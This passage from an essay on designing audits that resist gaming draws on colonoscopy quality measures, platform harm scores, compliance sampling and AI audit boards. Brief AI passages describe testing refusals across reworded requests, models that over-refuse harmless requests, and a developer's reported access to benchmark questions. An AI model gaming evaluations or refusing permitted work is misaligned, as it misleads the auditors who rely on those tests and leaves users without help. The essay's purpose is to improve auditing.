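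Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no pass mark, which is suitably mild for so weak a proxy. However, it does not require any follow-up, even though a ratio below 0.8 on a reasonable number of applicants would justify examining how the tool scores people and whether the things it rewards matter for the job.

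## Designing an audit that resists gaming and rechecking it

Every defence against gaming has drawbacks, so an auditor should start with defences that completely remove an opportunity for gaming and use detection for whatever remains. The American rule removed the opportunity for most relabelling when it began to count screening, surveillance and diagnostic colonoscopies together.

### Scoring equivalent versions alike

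Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, worked out a general form of this defence for online platforms. British and European regulators increasingly accept scores as evidence that a platform protects its users. Suppose an automatic detector rates each post a platform recommends to children from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the platform's score is the average rating. Detectors react to wording, so one might rate a harmful post at 0.85 and a reworded version at 0.10. The platform can then pass by recommending reworded versions, while children see as much harmful material as before.

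To prevent this, the auditor groups posts that have the same meaning and gives every post in a group the group's highest score. Rewording a post then can't lower its score. Burnat and Davidson prove that any other rule that scores equivalent versions alike and never lowers a detector's score must give scores at least as high.

The repaired score also limits how much harm a passing platform can do. Let $H$ be the share of recommendations that are harmful, $M$ the average repaired score, and $\alpha$ the lowest repaired score of any harmful group. Each harmful recommendation contributes at least $\alpha$ to the average, so $\alpha H \le M$, and therefore

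$$H \le \frac{M}{\alpha}$$

Their main example has four harmless posts and three harmful groups:

| Harmful group | Score of original | Score of reworded version | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Suppose the audit allows an average score of 0.20. With the repair, every harmful post scores at least 0.85, so at most $0.20/0.85 \approx 23.5\%$ of the recommendations can be harmful. Without it, a harmful post can score as low as 0.10, and the bound becomes $0.20/0.10 = 200\%$, which places no limit on the harmful share.

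A platform could fully exploit the missing guarantee. In the simulation, the most engaging selection that passed the unrepaired audit contained only harmful posts and had an average score of 0.15. After the repair, the most engaging passing selection was 7.4% harmful. Engagement fell by 18%, which is a reason to expect platforms to resist the change.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor publishes the groups in advance, all versions in a group are equally harmful, and the platform does not invent versions outside the list. The detector must also recognise at least one version in every harmful group. For example, if the highest score in some harmful group is 0.05, the ceiling is 4.0, and the auditor has to improve the detector or report that group separately.

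Labelling mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If each version has up to an 18% chance of carrying the wrong label, and the lowest harmful group scores 0.90, the ceiling on expected harm rises from 0.222 to 0.402. People have to check every version, because the platform could recommend only the mislabelled posts even if the average error rate is low. Three one-minute judgments for each of 20 versions take an hour per group. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on invented scores, not on a real platform.

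A similar rule would suit a test of whether an AI model refuses dangerous requests. The auditor would put each request in several wordings and score the model on its worst answer. But a model's answers vary from one try to the next, so the worst of ten will look worse than a typical answer even if the wording makes no difference. The auditor would need to allow for this when setting the threshold.

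### Random dates, minimum samples and escalation

A good measure doesn't help if the auditee can choose when and on how many cases to report honestly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an organisation that reports a rate in each of 12 rounds, while an auditor checks some of them. The auditor flags a reported rate $p$, based on $n$ cases, if it differs from the true rate by more than

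$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a reported rate of 40%, this tolerance is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 10 with 100. A 5-point misstatement therefore fails the check with 1,000 cases but passes with 100, which gives an organisation that wants to misstate its rate a reason to report on fewer cases.

An organisation can also misstate its rate when nobody is checking. In the simulation, an organisation that knew which four rounds the auditor would check reported honestly in those and overstated its rate by 5 points in the other eight, and the auditor never detected it.

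To keep an organisation from knowing when it will be checked, the auditor can announce that it will check four of the 12 rounds, chosen at random, without saying which. In all 30 simulated runs, this caught an organisation that misstated every round, on average by about the second round. An organisation could instead guess the four dates and report honestly only on those, but it would escape only if all four guesses were right, a chance of 1 in 495. Occasional cheating is harder to catch. An organisation that misstates one round escapes two times in three, and one that misstates three rounds escapes about one time in four.

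Random timing also requires honest organisations to keep their records ready all year. It adds little to an audit that already counts every eligible case, as the ADR does.

A minimum sample, or floor, deals with the other weakness. Burnat and Davidson's simulated auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. At 500 cases the tolerance is 4.3 points, so a 5-point misstatement fails. But the floor also flags every honest auditee with fewer cases, such as a doctor who does 300 screening colonoscopies a year. An auditor could instead treat a small sample as inconclusive and pool several years or inspect the records, which costs more but doesn't penalize doctors with small practices.

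The auditor also has to set the floor high enough to allow for repeated checks. In the simulation, an honest organisation that faced four checks had a 17–20% chance of at least one false flag. To keep that chance near 5%, the auditor has to widen the tolerance by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.5. The tolerance at 500 cases then becomes 5.5 points, so the 5-point misstatement passes again. The auditor would need a floor of about 600 cases to catch it.

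Escalation saves effort on honest auditees. The auditor plans only two checks, but checks every remaining round after finding a gap of more than 4 points. Against steady misstatement, the auditor ended up making eight checks and left four rounds unchecked, compared with eight unchecked under four regular checks. Escalation alone fails if the organisation knows the two planned dates, because it can report honestly on them and never trigger the extra checks. It also fails against small samples, where the auditor checks more often but each gap still falls within the tolerance. An auditor who relies on escalation therefore also needs private dates and a floor.

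In these simulations, the auditor has the advantage of knowing the true rate exactly. An auditor who had to estimate it from a separate sample of 1,000 cases would need a tolerance of about 4.3 points instead of 3. The simulated organisations also follow fixed recipes and face no penalties, and Burnat and Davidson chose sample sizes at which the loopholes would appear. The results show how the loopholes work, but not how often real organisations use them.

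### Measures that are hard to inflate together

An auditor can make gaming harder by adding a second measure that gets worse, or at least fails to improve, when someone games the first. The ADR excludes every adenoma after the first in each patient, but adenomas per colonoscopy, the total number found divided by the number of examinations, includes them. If two doctors each find adenomas in 35 of 100 patients, they have the same ADR. The one who searches the whole bowel and finds an average of 1.5 adenomas in each of those 35 patients has 0.53 adenomas per colonoscopy, while the one who always stops after the first adenoma has 0.35.

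In the simulation by MacKenzie and colleagues, adenomas per colonoscopy was also slightly better than the ADR at measuring skill. With one year of data, its correlation with doctors' true ability was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the ADR. After adjustment for patient mix and small numbers, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. But none of the simulated doctors stopped early, so the simulation couldn't test whether the measure detects this behavior, which is the main reason for adding it.

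Adenomas per colonoscopy also has weaknesses, so it works better as a supplement to the ADR than as a replacement. One patient with 12 adenomas adds 0.12 to a doctor's average over 100 examinations, but only one percentage point to the ADR. A doctor might also record a growth removed in pieces as several growths.

The right second measure depends on the kind of gaming the auditor expects. Software that finds more tiny adenomas will probably raise both the ADR and adenomas per colonoscopy, so an auditor worried about software should also measure the detection of advanced growths. An audit that uses the polyp detection rate can also track the share of removed growths that turn out to be harmless. For AI models, the auditor can pair a test of refusing harmful requests with a test of answering harmless ones, since models that do well on one often do badly on the other. A commentary on MDedge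 suggests balancing measures of too little care with measures of too much.

Each added measure brings more false flags. If two independent measures each wrongly flag 5% of good doctors, together they flag almost 10%. The auditor can limit the harm by using the second measure only to choose whom to look at more closely. More measures also mean more data to collect. The National Academy of Medicine's *Observations from the Field* warns that too many measures blur an institution's priorities and take time, staff and money away from improving care. Adding one measure aimed at the most likely kind of gaming is probably better than adding ten that nobody has time to read.

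### Finding gaming in the results

An auditor can look for the same bunching at a cut-off that researchers found in English waiting times and New York examination marks. In these invented results from an audit with a minimum ADR of 35%, the expected numbers come from a smooth curve fitted to the scores further from the line:

| ADR | Doctors expected from the curve | Doctors observed |
|---|---|---|
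| 32–33% | 40 | 41 |
| 33–34% | 42 | 32 |
| 34–35% | 44 | 24 |
| 35–36% | 46 | 72 |
| 36–37% | 48 | 52 |
| 37–38% | 50 | 49 |

The two rows below the line have thirty fewer doctors than expected from the curve, and the two rows above it have thirty more. Chance is a poor explanation, because 72 of the 96 doctors who scored between 34% and 36% were above the line, compared with about 49 expected from the curve, give or take 5. About a quarter of the 124 doctors between 35% and 37% would probably have scored below 35% if the line had not been there.

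The auditor still doesn't know which doctors those are, or whether they did anything wrong. English emergency departments bunched at four hours partly because they really did treat patients faster. A very sharp peak in ADRs, though, suggests that doctors watched their running totals and changed something late in the year, perhaps by searching harder in December or changing which examinations they counted. Better technique alone would spread the extra passes over several percentage points, because a doctor whose true ADR is 35% will score anywhere from about 30% to 40% on 100 examinations.

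Small numbers can also create a peak at the cut-off without any gaming. A doctor with 20 examinations can score 30%, 35% or 40%, but nothing in between. The auditor should therefore look for similar peaks at 30% and 40%, where nothing depends on the score. A change in the cut-off gives a better test. If a peak at 25% under the old American minimum moved to 35% under the new one, small numbers couldn't explain the move.

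Bunching tests miss anyone who inflates a score well past the threshold. To catch them, the auditor can compare the audited measure with one that the same trick can't change. In the earlier relabelling example, a doctor with 100 ambiguous patients raised a screening ADR from 30% to 39%, but the detection rate over all 300 patients stayed at 30%. When the screening ADR rises and the overall rate doesn't, the auditor has good reason to read the records.

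A comparison of periods with and without monitoring is harder to interpret. *Challenges Facing the Detection of Colonic Polyps* notes that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rises significantly when doctors know that someone is monitoring them. Some of that rise may be a real improvement in care that lapses when monitoring stops, in which case the remedy is to keep monitoring.

Spot checks of records give the most direct evidence of gaming. If someone has altered 5% of a clinic's records, a random sample of only 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. If only 1% are altered, the auditor needs about 300 for the same chance. The sample should be random, but the auditor can add records from auditees who only just passed. To recognise an altered record, the auditor has to compare it with something the auditee didn't write, such as the pathologist's report.

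Letting someone else do the recording may be cheaper. The inflated marks in New York State's school examinations disappeared after teachers at other schools took over the marking.

### Rechecking the measure against outcomes

A measure can also stop working without any gaming, because technology, patients or auditees change. Douglas Corley, who led the Californian study of the ADR, set out nine qualities of a good measure in a 2022 editorial. MDedge's *Colonoscopy in FIT-based screening demands higher ADR* lists them as trustworthy, important, strategic, relevant, actionable, simple, gaming-resistant, time-stamped and owned. The last two presumably mean that the measure covers a stated period and that someone is responsible for it.

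Grouping equivalent versions, keeping dates private and adding a second measure all make an audit harder to game but less simple. In the talk *Developing uniform global standards for colonoscopy quality*, Corley (2023) recommended a short list of measures that are measurable, practical, modifiable and associated with an outcome, and warned that measures people always meet may not be useful.

A measure's association with an outcome is the part of validation most likely to go unchecked. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found supporting evidence for few of the quality measures it identified, and suggested that health services could discard those without a demonstrated benefit. The American College of Physicians' *ACP Calls for Better Performance Measures Relevant to Internal Medicine* (2025) describes a review that rejected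 measures already in use. Of five measures for bowel cancer screening and follow-up, the college supported only one, which tracks hospital visits in the week after a colonoscopy. Its objections to the others included poor agreement with current evidence, encouraging screening outside the recommended ages, and a lack of testing at the level where payers applied them. That level matters because a measure that works for a whole health plan may be far too noisy for one doctor.

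An auditor should fix the date of the next recheck when the audit begins, and work out how much data it will need. Let $b$ be the size of the expected change in risk per point of the proxy, on a logarithmic scale, and $s$ the standard deviation of the proxy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the association, the recheck needs roughly this many bad outcomes:

$$D = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(b\,s)^2}$$

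If cancer risk falls by 3% per point of ADR, $b$ is about 0.03. If doctors' ADRs have a standard deviation of eight points, the recheck needs about 130 cancers. At 7 cancers per 10,000 person-years, that means following about 38,000 patients for five years. If the audit has brought doctors closer together and the standard deviation has fallen to five points, the recheck needs about 340 cancers, or 97,000 patients followed for the same period. Clustering of patients by doctor would raise these figures. An audit that narrows the differences between doctors therefore makes its proxy harder to recheck, and a small programme may have to pool its data with others.

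Yearly checks for bunching and altered records can fill the gap between outcome studies. The auditor should also write down in advance what each result will lead to, before anyone has a reputation or an income to defend. For the ADR, the plan might look like this:

| Result of the recheck | Response |
|---|---|
| Higher ADRs still go with fewer cancers | Keep the measure and review the cut-off |
| No association, ADRs are now close together, and cancers have fallen | Keep collecting the ADR, but stop ranking doctors by it |
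| No association, ADRs have risen, and cancers have not fallen | Suspend penalties, look for gaming, and retire the measure if a second study agrees |
| Nearly everyone passes | Raise the cut-off if outcome data support it; otherwise audit less often |

The second study matters because a recheck with an 80% chance of detecting the association would fail a proxy that is as good as ever one time in five. Suspending penalties in the meantime does less harm than punishing doctors based on a broken measure or discarding a working one.

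Auditors can also bring back a retired measure. The commentary on MDedge suggests rotating sets of measures over time, which reduces the burden of collecting them all at once. If auditees don't know which set comes next, rotation may also keep them from neglecting measures not currently in use. However, it makes comparing one year with another somewhat harder.

### Why Medicare dropped the ADR

The American government's health insurance programme for older people, Medicare, offers an example of retirement without a plan. Medicare adjusts some doctors' payments according to quality scores. In 2019 the agency that runs it decided to remove the ADR from that scheme from 2020, and Becker's ASC Review's *3 changes in Medicare's 2020 final rule affecting GI practices* confirms that the decision became final. Three gastroenterologists set out the agency's reasons and their professional societies'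 objections in The Hospitalist's *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?*

The agency objected that patients' diet, income and location could affect a doctor's ADR, so a doctor who missed adenomas might still score well by seeing high-risk patients. It was right that patient mix matters. The societies replied that studies had found no effect of patients' income or sex mix on the ADR. That is hard to reconcile with the guideline at the time, which set a minimum ADR of 30% for male patients and 20% for female patients. The societies' offer to help develop a version standardised for age and sex was a better answer.

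The agency went too far in calling the ADR an "incidence measure" that doesn't assess the quality of care. The link between ADR and cancer in the Californian study remained after adjustment for patient differences, so chance variation in patient mix can't easily explain it.

Its strongest objection was that the payment formula treats 100% as perfect performance, while no doctor can reach an ADR of 100% because many patients have no adenomas. The agency said that the ADR might still suit other programmes. That distinction is sensible, but the agency could have changed the formula instead. The societies pointed out that Medicare already gave full marks to anyone who scored 90% or more on blood pressure and diabetes. It could have given full marks for the ADR at a much lower figure.

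The agency also wanted quality measures to fit better with its cost measures. It thought a new measure was necessary but wouldn't keep the ADR in the meantime. None of the reasons given in The Hospitalist was evidence that doctors were gaming the ADR or that its link with cancer had weakened. The societies later talked with the agency about a modified version that doctors could report through a clinical registry. If the agency had said at the start what would lead it to drop a measure, the two sides could at least have argued about whether the ADR met those conditions.

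### Who sets the standard, and who pays the auditor

The people being audited benefit from easy standards, and they often know more about the work than anyone else. Corley quotes a European guideline on the technique for removing polyps. There were too few data to set a reliable minimum, so the guideline proposed 80%, which seemed "relatively easy to achieve". A specialist society can be honest and still prefer a threshold that its members will meet.

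The standard's technical details can matter as much as its cut-off. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, a stricter rule for deciding which posts were equivalent split a harmful pair into two groups. The lower-scoring version kept its score of 0.10, and the ceiling at a limit of 0.20 went back to 2.0. A platform could therefore undo the repair without changing the limit, by persuading the standard-setter that two versions were different.

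Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue for a permanent independent body to set and update AI auditing standards. They say that companies' internal audits easily turn into publicity, that standards written by the industry lack credibility, and that ordinary regulation goes out of date. They point to independent bodies in aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines. Such a body would suit the rechecking described above, because someone has to be responsible for the timetable and have the authority to retire a test.

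Manheim and colleagues base their case for an AI board on comparisons with other industries, but they acknowledge that companies have captured some medicines regulators, which came to serve the industry. An AI board would face the same pressure, and many of the people with the right expertise work for the developers. The board would also need to control the tests. Manheim and colleagues report that OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions, and many of the answers, of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. Even if a developer never trains on such questions, it can use them to choose which version of a model to release.

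Auditors can also have a financial reason to pass a company that should fail. Suppose a company pays its auditor $50,000 a year and would replace it after a failed audit. If the auditor expected four more years of work, an honest fail would cost it $200,000. A regulator could have a second auditor repeat one audit in ten, but the penalty for a false pass would then have to exceed $2 million to outweigh that loss. Few firms that do audits of this size could pay such a fine, and the regulator would have to prove that the pass was false rather than a reasonable difference of judgment.

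Removing auditors' reason to be lenient is easier. All audited companies could pay into a common fund, which the regulator would use to pay randomly assigned auditors a fixed fee. A company then couldn't reward an auditor for a pass by hiring it for the next audit. Repeat audits would still be useful, because an auditor on a fixed fee may be tempted to do as little as possible. The regulator would have to run the fund and find enough competent auditors, which may be difficult for frontier AI. It must also ensure that auditors can't expect consultancy work or jobs from the companies they audit, since either prospect would give them a reason to be lenient again.
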